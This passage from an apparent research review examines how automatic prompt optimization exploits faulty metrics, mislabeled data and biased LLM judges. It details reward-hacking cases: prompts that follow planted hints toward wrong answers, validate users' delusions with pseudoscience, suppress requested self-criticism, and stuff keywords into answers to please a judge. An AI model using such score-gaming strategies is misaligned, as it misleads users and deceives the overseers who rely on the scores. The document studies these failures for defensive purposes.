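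A search can also pick up the wrong convention for phrasing answers. Giummarra and colleagues found that the SkillOpt edit that lowered DeepSeek's held-out score on HotpotQA favored answers such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" over "8,211". A reader would accept either answer, but each gets an F1 of only 0.4 when the other is the reference. The rule therefore helps on questions where the annotator kept the qualifier and hurts on the rest. It may not explain the whole loss, because GEPA's prompt for the same task contained a similar rule and lost less than a point.

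### Unreadable outputs in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures during several months of automatic prompt optimization in production. It covers ten evaluation suites, each with 9 to 100 test cases and its own scoring method. Nine suites involve reviewing legal and commercial documents, and in the tenth a language model rates the quality of code in 54 repositories. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how common they are, because the pass rates come from single runs, all the models belong to one unnamed family, and Wahi, the sole author, can't release the systems.

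In one case, an optimizer was rewriting the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The metric was the average distance between the model's scores and the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the model wrote prose that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search selected the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, although the same report lists it among the incidents that automatic checks stopped.

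A constant 3 does well on this metric because it is never more than 2 points off. Suppose experts rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4. A constant 3 is off by 0.5 on average. A model that rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25, even though it correctly identifies the best repository and the constant provides no information. The constant has a lower error only when the model's ratings are poor. In Wahi's later experiments, the rating model started with an average error of 0.67, which a constant 3 would probably not have beaten.

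In the opposite failure, an edit changed an agent's output from a single JSON object (a text format that programs can read) to a list of findings. The agent's classifications were correct, but the scoring program was written to read an object, so it crashed. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or produced a pass rate of 0%, which made the search discard a good edit.

The default score that a program assigns to outputs it cannot read is part of the metric. If this default is higher than the average score of readable outputs, a prompt that makes outputs unreadable raises the overall average. Setting the default to 0 removes this loophole but gives no credit to correct answers in an unexpected format.

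Wahi's compliance suites used the 0.50 overlap threshold to check extracts from contracts. Agents often quoted only the operative sentence or replaced part of a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers do. Many of these extracts failed the check even though people considered them correct. A search using this metric would tend to favor prompts that ask for longer quotations, even if nobody wants them.

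Even a sound scoring rule gives meaningless results if agents can find the answers. On one suite of 47 contract cases, scores fell from 100% to 68.1% once agents could no longer reach stored answers.

### A wrong label that removed correct rules

In Wahi's system, a program converted human contract reviewers' comments into labels. If a record lacked a particular string, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement was labeled "compliant" although it lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the metric counted this as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its task. Wahi gives no figures for how much worse it became.

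A simple count shows when such a deletion pays. Suppose the agent needs a certain rule to answer m cases correctly, and w of those cases have the wrong label. Deleting the rule turns w failures into passes and m − w passes into failures, so the number of passes changes by

w − (m − w) = 2w − m

The score rises if more than half of the relevant labels are wrong. This is unlikely in a large suite with a few scattered errors, but seven of Wahi's ten suites had fewer than 20 cases. In a suite that small, a rule might affect only one case, and a single wrong label would then be enough to raise the score. Wahi's loop also kept edits that left the pass rate unchanged, so it could have kept a rule that affected one wrongly labeled case and one correctly labeled case. The errors were also systematic, because the faulty program could mislabel any violation whose record lacked the string.

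As an agent improves, wrong labels also account for a larger share of the failures an optimizer reads. Suppose 3% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong and the agent's own mistakes are unrelated to them. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the metric marks 7.7% of its answers as failures, and 37% of those failures are correct answers with wrong labels. If the agent improves to 99%, the failure rate drops to 3.9%, but 75% of the remaining failures come from wrong labels. An optimizer that reads only failures, as GEPA does by default in DSPy, would then mostly fit label errors.

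Melcer and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they trained prompts on false answers, which seems to conflict with Wahi's experience. The results may differ because a prompt needed an answer key or an odd rule to match their false answers, while in Wahi's case deleting a few lines was enough.

Wrong labels can also do harm inside the prompt, because optimizers such as MIPROv2 add worked examples to it. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) measured this effect on tasks where a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. When 10% of the examples had a wrong but similar label, the score fell by 1.8 points but stayed 8.1 points above the score without examples. At 30%, the examples raised the score by 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.9, so they may no longer have helped.

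### Why search makes these defects worse

In a single evaluation, one wrong label among 17 cases shifts the pass rate by about 6 points, and someone who reads the case may notice the error.

A case with a wrong label can fail in every round until the optimizer finds an edit that satisfies the label. The edit raises the score, so the search keeps it and builds later edits on the changed prompt. The wrong label can push later edits in the same direction if it also affects how the optimizer explains its other failures. Wahi compares this to climbing the evaluator's error instead of averaging it out. The comparison holds only when an edit can exploit the defect and the optimizer proposes it, but a long search gives the optimizer many chances to find such an edit.

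A larger validation set doesn't help if the same faulty program processes the new examples. The same share of them will have the defect, and the search will more reliably select prompts that score higher by exploiting it.

### Gains in the form of an answer

Some prompts score higher because they lead the model to put a correct answer where the scorer can parse it. Whether this exploits the metric depends on who or what will use the answer.

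Giummarra and colleagues divide gains into three kinds: gains in content, where more answers are correct; gains in answer form, where the model more often gives a complete final answer that the scorer can recognize; and gains in completed requests, where fewer requests time out or fail before returning a response.

The GEPA prompt that raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 points is mostly advice about answer format. It tells the model to reply with only the final answer, inside the box that the scorer checks. It asks for exact values, such as 12π rather than 37.7, and for parentheses around multiple-choice letters because this "matches the expected gold format". It also includes a few mathematical reminders, such as the formula for the area of a trapezoid.

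Giummarra and colleagues examined all 22 test problems whose outcome changed. The last column converts their counts into points on the 250 problems.

| What changed | Fixed | Broken | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final answer appeared, or went missing | 12 | 3 | +3.6 |
| The same value took the form of the reference | 6 | 0 | +2.4 |
| The answer had a different value | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |

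They found no case in which the new prompt corrected a visible mathematical error. In the 12 cases where only the new prompt produced an answer, the model had reached its 4,096-token limit under the seed prompt without showing one. A user with the same limit would benefit from the new prompt. With a higher limit, the seed prompt might have produced some of those answers too, but this can't be checked because the records don't include the model's unfinished reasoning.

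The six changes in form included "106°" instead of "106" and "(E)" instead of "E". These changes would not help a student reading the answers. They would help only if the answers went to a program that, like the scorer, treats the two forms as different.

With Qwen, GEPA's prompt fixed 22 answers and broke 3, and the same number of requests timed out with either prompt. Accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on difficult problems and stayed the same on easy ones. This looks more like better mathematics. However, a model is also most likely to run out of tokens on difficult problems, and the item-by-item check covered only DeepSeek.

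An earlier Qwen run shows that a score can rise because fewer requests fail. The score rose from 80.4% to 85.2% with GEPA's prompt, but failed requests also fell from 40 to 26. Among the requests that returned a response, about 95% of answers were correct with either prompt. The server had problems during that run, and the two prompts ran at different times, so GEPA's prompt may not have caused any of the improvement.

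### When software reads the output

Form matters much more when the output goes to another program. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o grade-school math problems and a short handwritten prompt that asked for JSON. When a lenient parser extracted the answers from the output, whatever their format, 95.7% were correct. But none of the outputs was valid JSON, because the model wrapped every object in a code fence (the markers that set off code in a chat window). After Galeone and colleagues optimized the prompt, 95.2% of the outputs were both correct and valid.

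The optimized prompt didn't improve the model's mathematics, but it would let a program that accepts only plain JSON use nearly all of the model's answers instead of none. A program that already removes code fences would gain almost nothing. A developer could get most of the same benefit by adding a line of code to remove the fences.

Parsers can also cause correct answers to be scored as wrong during a search. When Galeone and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B on harder problems, two of their five runs ended with prompts that made the model write an extra backslash before the answer. The parser didn't recognize this form, so measured accuracy was close to zero even though the model had solved many of the problems.

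Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, studied the opposite case, in which a lenient metric ignores a format rule that the user may need. They optimized prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which turns a language model's criticism into edits. The seed prompt asked for a single JSON object "and nothing else". The metric extracted the first JSON object anywhere in the output and checked the answer inside by exact match. The HotpotQA results below are averaged over three runs of each optimizer.

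| Result | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19% | 54% | 41% | 52% |
| No readable object, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19% | 62% | 64% | 55% |
| Reasoning before the object, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

The optimized prompts often led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, although nearly all of them still contained the key phrase of the format rule. Many outputs reached the 200-token limit before the object appeared. The searches had used the same limit, so they selected these prompts despite the missing answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every output contained a readable object, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three optimizers to the highest.

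These prompts would help a program that can find JSON anywhere in a long output, but a program that accepts only a bare object would fail on every output that begins with reasoning. The seed prompt often failed to produce a bare object too, since the model put a code fence around the object in 370 of 450 outputs. But removing a fence is much easier than recovering an answer from a truncated output.

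Han and Kim also measured exact match on SQuAD 2.0, which rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%. Every output contained a readable object from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 can presumably find a short answer in a passage without much help, so much of the rise may have come from answers worded more like the references.

Their study also shows how a scoring rule can make one fault look like several. They had preregistered the hypothesis that optimization damages requirements the metric doesn't score. With the 200-token limit, violations of a rule about citing valid sources rose by 11 to 42 points on HotpotQA, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis. But the scoring rule counted an output without a readable object as a violation of every requirement on its content, and such outputs made up 98% of the new citation violations. With a 1,024-token limit, citation violations were slightly less frequent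 than under the seed prompt.

### Stricter instructions than the user gave

Prompt optimizers can also raise scores on rule-based metrics by making a prompt's requirements stricter than the rules that check them. IFEval is a benchmark in which a program checks requirements such as a minimum number of sentences. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) selected 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts and optimized each one separately. One optimizer, TextGrad, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". In another case, an optimizer lowered a 300-word limit to 200.

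A response with exactly 65 sentences satisfies the original request, so the pass is genuine. The extra restriction gives a safety margin to a model that counts badly, but it also narrows the range of responses the user can get. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions lower response quality in ways the metric doesn't capture, but they didn't measure that loss.

Singhal and colleagues used an LLM judge to find prompts that gamed the checks. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own optimizer, PrefPO. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the true rates are probably lower. TextGrad's prompts passed all 20 attempts in 84.5% of cases and PrefPO's in 82.4%, a difference well within the noise. When they told PrefPO to make only minimal changes, the judge flagged 31% of its prompts, but the pass rate fell to 75.7%.

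## How does prompt search exploit a language model that grades answers?

An LLM judge will usually accept "Napoleon" where exact match requires "Napoleon's". It can also grade work that has no single right answer, such as a legal argument or a research report. But its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a rule, and a prompt search can find them by trial and error.

### From a rubric to a score

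A judge receives a rubric, the answer and any reference material, and writes a verdict. An ordinary program then turns the verdicts into a number. For the research agent that Lumer and colleagues optimized, one judge reads a claim from the agent's report and up to 5,000 characters of the page it cites. The judge returns 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, along with a reason. Another judge decides in the same way whether the page is relevant. The program averages each kind of verdict over all the citations and computes

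score = answer × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

Here "answer" is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a correct report has ten citations with working links and perfect numbering, and the judges find nine of the cited pages relevant and six of the claims supported. Its score is 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.85.

A score can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistake. If the supporting sentence comes after the cutoff, the judge never receives it. Because the program averages over citations, leaving out claims that are hard to support can also raise a report's score, even if readers want those claims.

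### Random and consistent errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score that a judge gives as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The grader's error consists of bias, which follows some feature of the answer, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and noise, which follows no feature. This distinction comes from work on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its reward, but it also applies to optimizing prompts.

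Suppose the noise in a judge's scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer, and the judge also adds 0.1 whenever an answer contains a certain phrase. The noise in the average score has a standard error of 0.03 on 100 answers and 0.015 on 400. It can still make a search pick the wrong candidate, but no rewrite of the prompt can make the noise favorable again on fresh examples. A prompt that puts the phrase into every answer, however, gains 0.1 at either sample size and gains it again on fresh examples.

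Wahi describes several consistent errors by judges in production systems. The judge that rated code was lenient towards code that looked tidy. One service never released the memory it allocated, so it would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional names, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave this program a 4 and called its error handling defensive. If a search used this judge to improve a coding model, it would raise the score more easily by tidying names than by fixing memory leaks.

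Other judges misjudged the severity of errors. One contract clause had an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and also a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. An optimizer that reads this failure may add a rule about punctuation to the prompt.

The judge's third kind of error was requiring one particular phrasing. In one case, an agent and a human reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, and the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

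The judge's comments can also mislead an optimizer. Wahi points out that a judge that must write its score first then writes a reason to justify it. The reason may have little to do with what lowered the score, but an optimizer such as GEPA uses it to decide what to change in the prompt.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

In one of Wahi's optimization runs, a language model judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

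The exact rates need some caution because they come from small and different numbers of explanations. Wahi's suites with this kind of judge had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% must be 3 of 13, while 80.0% is not possible with 13 cases. Still, a rise from 3 of 13 to, say, 12 of 15 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The score after the change may even have been more accurate, since the judge had been failing sound explanations because they lacked a phrase, and 23.1% was probably too low. The gain would still be false, because it reflects a change in the judge's error, not in the agent's work. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell this from a large improvement in the agent.

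### Do gains carry over to another judge?

A prompt that exploits one judge's grading tendencies should raise scores less when a judge with different tendencies grades the answers. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on open questions from Swiss law exams. They optimized prompts for four models with feedback from either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. They used 60 questions for feedback and 240 to choose between prompts. Both judges then graded the models' answers to 2,541 test questions. The table gives the gains over the seed prompt in points out of 100.

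| Model answering | Qwen-optimized prompt, graded by Qwen / DeepSeek | DeepSeek-optimized prompt, graded by DeepSeek / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 / 3.9 | 4.7 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 / 12.1 | 6.0 / 5.8 |

Every prompt's score rose under both judges, so none of the searches depended entirely on one judge's quirks. The prompts optimized with DeepSeek's feedback lost about a quarter of their average gain when Qwen graded the answers. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the strict judge, whose feedback led to narrow instructions about particular articles of law.

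The table doesn't fit that explanation very well. A prompt overfitted to DeepSeek should do especially well when DeepSeek is the judge. But for three of the four models, the prompt optimized with Qwen's feedback beat the one optimized with DeepSeek's, even when DeepSeek was the judge. It seems more likely that DeepSeek's strict feedback produced worse prompts. However, the study ran only one search per combination and had no lawyers grade the answers, so some of the gains under both judges could come from biases the judges share.

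### Three tasks with a known exploit

Biddulph and Carroll built tasks with exploits they knew in advance, so they could measure the true reward as well as the proxy. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GEPA optimized its prompt, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus to write the revisions. Each search was limited to 1,000 task attempts and used 50 validation examples.

In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions include a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example in a block of metadata or fake grading code. The proxy rewards the hinted answer if there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always requires the correct answer. This task uses answer matching instead of a judge.

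In Targeted Sycophancy, a user asks whether a delusional idea is true, such as that the streetlights are spying on them. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. For trusting users, the proxy is a judge's rating of how strongly the response agrees with the idea, while for skeptical users the judge rates qualities such as empathy, correct facts and a more realistic explanation. The true reward is based on these same qualities for all users and penalizes agreement with the delusion.

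In Word Chain, the model has to link two words through common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge reads the whole response and decides whether the links are valid, so an honest list of flaws can lower the score. The true reward is the average of the judge's score for the chain with all commentary removed and a second score, which is 1 if the response contains real self-criticism and 0 if it doesn't.

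In the main runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer to write strategies that maximize the reward, whether or not they were exploits. The proxy reward and the rate of exploitation generally rose, while the true reward generally fell. The table shows the prompt with the highest proxy reward for each task and for each of the six types of hint in Hinted MMLU.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploitation rate |
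|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94 to 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are extreme cases rather than averages. For five of the eight prompts, the optimizer had also received responses from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

The Hinted MMLU figures follow almost directly from the design. One prompt told the model to choose any option marked with a black square, and the model always did, so it got full proxy reward and no true reward on the hinted half. Its overall proxy reward of 0.89 implies that it got 78% of the other questions right, which gives a true reward of 0.39. A model with the same ability that ignored the hints would have had a true reward of about 0.78 and a proxy reward of about 0.4.

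Word Chain gives better evidence about judges. The best prompt told the model to state "Valid." confidently for each link and never to express doubt. Half of the true reward was for self-criticism, and it averaged 0.08 because 92% of responses contained no real self-criticism. For the total to be 0.24, the other half, a judge's score for the chains without the commentary, must have averaged about 0.40. The proxy reward, from the same kind of judge reading the chains with the commentary, was 0.63, so more than a third of it came from the model's assurances that its own answer was right.

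### What changed without the instruction

Biddulph and Carroll told the optimizer to look for exploits because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them, perhaps due to their safety training. When they ran GEPA without this instruction, its final proxy reward was lower by 0.060 on Hinted MMLU, 0.045 on Targeted Sycophancy and 0.059 on Word Chain. Only the difference on Hinted MMLU was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the other two tasks had just nine runs per condition.

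Without being told to look for exploits, the optimizers still found the hints in Hinted MMLU, but on each of the two tasks with a judge, only one of the nine runs produced prompts with an exploitation rate above 60%. The main results therefore show what a capable optimizer can find when it looks for exploits, and they are a poor guide to how often ordinary searches produce prompts that rely on them.

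Wahi's vocabulary case happened without any such instruction, which is not very surprising because adding a few standard terms looks like a reasonable response to failed explanations. Telling a model to support a user's delusions, or to skip criticism the user asked for, is much more obviously wrong.

### Why the exploit usually appears in the text

Biddulph (2026) argues in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* that because prompt search doesn't change a model's weights, any strategy it discovers must be stated in the prompt, in language the model can follow. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, stores what a model has learned in its weights, where people can't read it.

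The prompts from the three tasks mostly support this. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy sorted users into believers and skeptics, and told the model to validate the believers' ideas with references to quantum physics. To test this more systematically, Biddulph and Carroll collected the responses in which a model had used the exploit and asked a judge whether the prompt described it. They did the same with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Across all judges, verdicts matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time.

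Among the models that exploited Word Chain most often, the prompts described the exploit in 93% of cases when the optimizer had been told to look for exploits, while the trained models' reasoning described it in 1%. In the only run that found the exploit without that instruction, the prompts described it in 32% of cases. An optimizer that isn't looking for exploits may therefore describe them less openly, but one run isn't enough to establish this.

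A prompt also doesn't need to mention an exploit that the model already uses. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized itself regardless of the prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Other prompts encouraged the exploit indirectly. Some told the model never to use a weak link but always to make the chain three words long, and the model usually used a weak link without mentioning it.

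A prompt can also describe an exploit that the model doesn't carry out. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint was an earlier answer from the assistant, and the user asked the model not to anchor on it. Prompts that told the model to repeat the earlier answer often failed. When Biddulph and Carroll tested one of these prompts without the user's request, the proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Removing the exploit passages

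If the exploit is written in the prompt, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll described the exploit to Gemini 3 Pro and asked it to remove every passage of the prompt that might cause the exploit, leaving the rest unchanged. Across the three tasks, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model used the exploit less often. For Word Chain, they also tried a general description of an exploit as any strategy that raises the score through a flaw in the grading.

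| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| After removal, specific description | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| After removal, general description | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The chains without commentary scored about 0.25 before the removal and 0.23 after it. Given how the true reward is defined, this means that nearly all of the improvement came from self-criticism that had returned. That result supports Biddulph and Carroll's view that useful advice can survive the removal, at least on this task.

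The general description worked about as well as the specific one on the other two tasks but helped very little on Word Chain. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it wasn't shown the user's message, which asks for a critique. Whether an instruction is an exploit can depend on what the user asked for, so a reviewer needs to see both the instruction and the user's message.

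Some prompts still caused exploitation after the obvious passages were removed. One still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the answer from the fake grading code more often. Another still recommended words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice such remnants. They are probably right about these examples, but a word list looks less suspicious to someone who doesn't already know the exploit.

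### Shortening the prompt

A reviewer also has to work out which instructions matter, because optimized prompts contain many that don't. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into small segments and propose which ones to delete. It made five proposals in each of 20 rounds and was given the length and score of every earlier version. The table shows three of the results.

| Prompt | Length in characters | Proxy reward |
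|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, fake grading code | 742 → 208 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 → 1,927 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 → 663 | 0.63 → 0.65 |

On every task, prompts could lose more than half their length and still keep at least 95% of the reward. The shortened prompts described the exploit as often as the originals did. The shortened prompt for the fake grading code contains only an instruction to follow that code regardless of the facts and a line about the answer format.

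Shortening a prompt makes an exploit easier to find but doesn't remove it, because the method keeps whatever earns proxy reward. It could also delete useful instructions that the proxy doesn't reward, such as a rule about politeness when the metric measures only factual accuracy.

### Comments and single numbers

A judge's comments can help an optimizer fix real faults, but they can also reveal what the judge scores highly. Lumer and colleagues compared four forms of feedback, using the same agent, examples and budget for each. The standard form scored each citation check separately and gave the optimizer the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. The other three were a coarser three-level score, an average of three rounds of judging, and a single overall number with no breakdown. They ran each version twice and scored all the resulting prompts with the standard metric on 120 new questions.

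| Feedback | Gain in the search | Gain on new questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on each check | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Comments, coarser score | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Comments, three rounds of judging | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| Single number | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Lumer and colleagues conclude that comments on each check made the gains transfer. This is plausible, because an optimizer given only a single number can't distinguish a broken link from a page that fails to support a claim, but the evidence is weak. One of the two searches that used a single number found no improvement, so the average of −0.021 implies that the other lost about 0.04. On 120 questions, that is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The comparison also seems to have removed the judges' written reasons and the separate scores together, so it can't show which helped.

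The finer score didn't beat the coarser one, and repeated judging didn't help. Averaging three verdicts reduces only the noise between repeated gradings of the same report. It doesn't reduce luck in the choice of 24 validation questions or the judge's bias. Lumer and colleagues call the last column a "gaming gap" and argue that weaker feedback leads to more gaming. But the differences are small for only two runs each, and selection luck alone produces a gap of this kind.

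Withholding written comments from the optimizer doesn't prevent exploitation. In Biddulph and Carroll's runs without a trained model to imitate, GEPA received only the responses and their numerical rewards, and the optimizers still found the hints in Hinted MMLU. A simple exploit can be easier to infer from scores than a real improvement is.

### Checking the judges

Because LLM judges produced most of the score, Lumer and colleagues checked them against a person and an LLM judge from another company. One of the researchers labeled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts, and each comparison used 45 of them. The table includes Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

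| Compared with the human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge, relevance | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| OpenAI judge, support | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, relevance | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, support | 80.0% | 0.61 |

Each OpenAI judge erred mostly in one direction. The relevance judge was too strict in all ten of its errors, marking pages as irrelevant when they didn't support the exact claim. The support judge was too lenient in seven of its nine errors, accepting pages that were on the claim's topic but didn't support it.

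The support judge accepted a net five citations too many out of 45, or 11 percentage points. Measured support rose 9.5 points, from 52.7% with the seed prompt to 62.2% with the optimized one, and this gain is unaffected if the judge was equally lenient towards both. But if its net leniency rose from 11 points with the seed prompt to 16 with the optimized one, 5 points of the gain would be false. Lumer and colleagues don't report the judges' errors separately for each prompt, so the overall agreement can't show whether the search exploited the judges.

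The check with another company's judge tests this more directly. On 12 new questions, the optimized prompt gained 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on OpenAI's judges favoring OpenAI's models. But with so few questions, each gain has a standard error of about 0.09. The check also can't detect errors that both companies' judges share.

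### Is there a rise-then-fall curve for prompts?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as training against a learned reward model raised the proxy reward, an independent measure of quality first improved and then got worse. If prompt search followed the same pattern, stopping early would keep most of the real gain.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. Wahi's later paper on optimizing the score cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing the best of many outputs by an imperfect score. Depending on the score's errors, true quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

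No study appears to have traced how the true reward changes throughout a prompt search. Wahi notes that the vocabulary case and the deleted tax rules are separate failures, not measurements along one search. Biddulph and Carroll plot only the proxy reward during their searches. Their final prompts show that the true reward can end up lower, but not whether it rose first.

The curve may also look different for prompts, because a search takes few steps and some of them are large. Biddulph and Carroll examined 632 prompts from 216 searches on Hinted MMLU, or about three per search. A single rewrite can tell the model to follow every hint, which would roughly halve the true reward in one step, so there may be no gradual decline that would show when to stop.

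## Why can a prompt that passes a held-out test still do worse in use?

In the billing example, the last 2 of the 20 points disappeared because customers asked different questions after launch. A held-out set from the archive could not have revealed this loss, since its questions came from the same source as the validation set. It would also miss faults that the metric doesn't measure, or that harm a small group of customers while the average rises. Its result also applies only to the model tested, which the company may later replace.

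### Harder versions of the same puzzles

Fu and colleagues define overfitting as a widening gap between training loss and loss on different inputs, so a prompt can count as overfitted even if it lowers both. Suppose a search on easy puzzles cuts the error rate there from 20% to 10%, and on hard puzzles from 50% to 45%. The gap grows from 30 to 35 points. A user mainly needs to know whether the prompt beats the seed prompt on the new inputs.

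Fu and colleagues blame long prompts full of narrow rules. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope is how relevant it is to an average input, from 0 to 1. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 180, while a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20. Nobody can measure scope directly, so their optimizer, TextReg, relies on a language model to judge whether it has changed.

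TextReg adds several checks to a search like TextGrad's. Before each rewrite, a language model sorts the feedback into general rules, fixes for particular cases, and matters of style, and passes on only the general rules. TextReg keeps a list of accepted rules and treats those that recur as more likely to be general. After the rewrite, it compares the new prompt with the previous one. It advises shortening the prompt if the text has grown by more than 20%, and generalizing or removing rules if they seem to have become narrower. The next rewrite follows this advice unless doing so would drop a correction the task needs.

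Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder puzzles with five and seven. Some puzzles involved logical deduction (working out the order of objects from clues), and others involved tracking (following a series of swaps). During the search, Qwen2.5-7B ran the prompts and GPT-4o revised them. Four other small models then ran the optimized prompts on the harder puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four searches per optimizer. The figures for the harder puzzles are also averaged over both sizes and all four models.

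| Prompt | Logical deduction, 3 objects | Logical deduction, 5 and 7 | Tracking, 3 objects | Tracking, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 91.0 | 52.3 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| TextGrad | 92.2 | 48.0 | 89.8 | 58.5 |
| TextReg | 91.5 | 54.2 | 86.0 | 66.2 |

On logical deduction, TextGrad's prompts did slightly better than the unoptimized prompt on held-out three-object puzzles but about 4 points worse on harder ones. On tracking, they beat the unoptimized prompt on both the easier and harder puzzles. TextReg's prompts improved less than TextGrad's on the easier puzzles but did best on the harder ones. The unoptimized prompt differed slightly between the easy and hard tests, but both versions told the model to think step by step.

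Extra computation explains much of TextReg's advantage over TextGrad. A TextReg run called GPT-4o 174 times, while a TextGrad run called it 84 times. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls by letting it choose among eight rewrites at every step, its average on the harder puzzles rose from 53.2 to 57.9. TextReg averaged 60.2, so the extra calls closed about two-thirds of the gap. Extra calls did not help REVOLVE, another optimizer in the comparison.

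The harder tests also changed both the puzzles and the model. On seven-object tracking puzzles, Llama 3 8B scored 38.0 with prompts that TextGrad optimized for Qwen2.5, and 47.6 with prompts it optimized for Llama 3 8B. TextReg's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. The change of model therefore seems to have lowered scores more here than the harder puzzles did. For Phi-3.5 Mini, which already solved more than 90% of these puzzles, optimizing the prompts on the same model used for testing made little difference.

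Prompt length alone doesn't explain the losses. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 289 tokens in nine steps, while accuracy on seven-object puzzles barely changed (42.0% to 43.2%). Accuracy then fell 3.4 points as the prompts grew to 351 tokens. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens compared with 160) but scored 3.1 points lower.

### Advice that suits one task and not another

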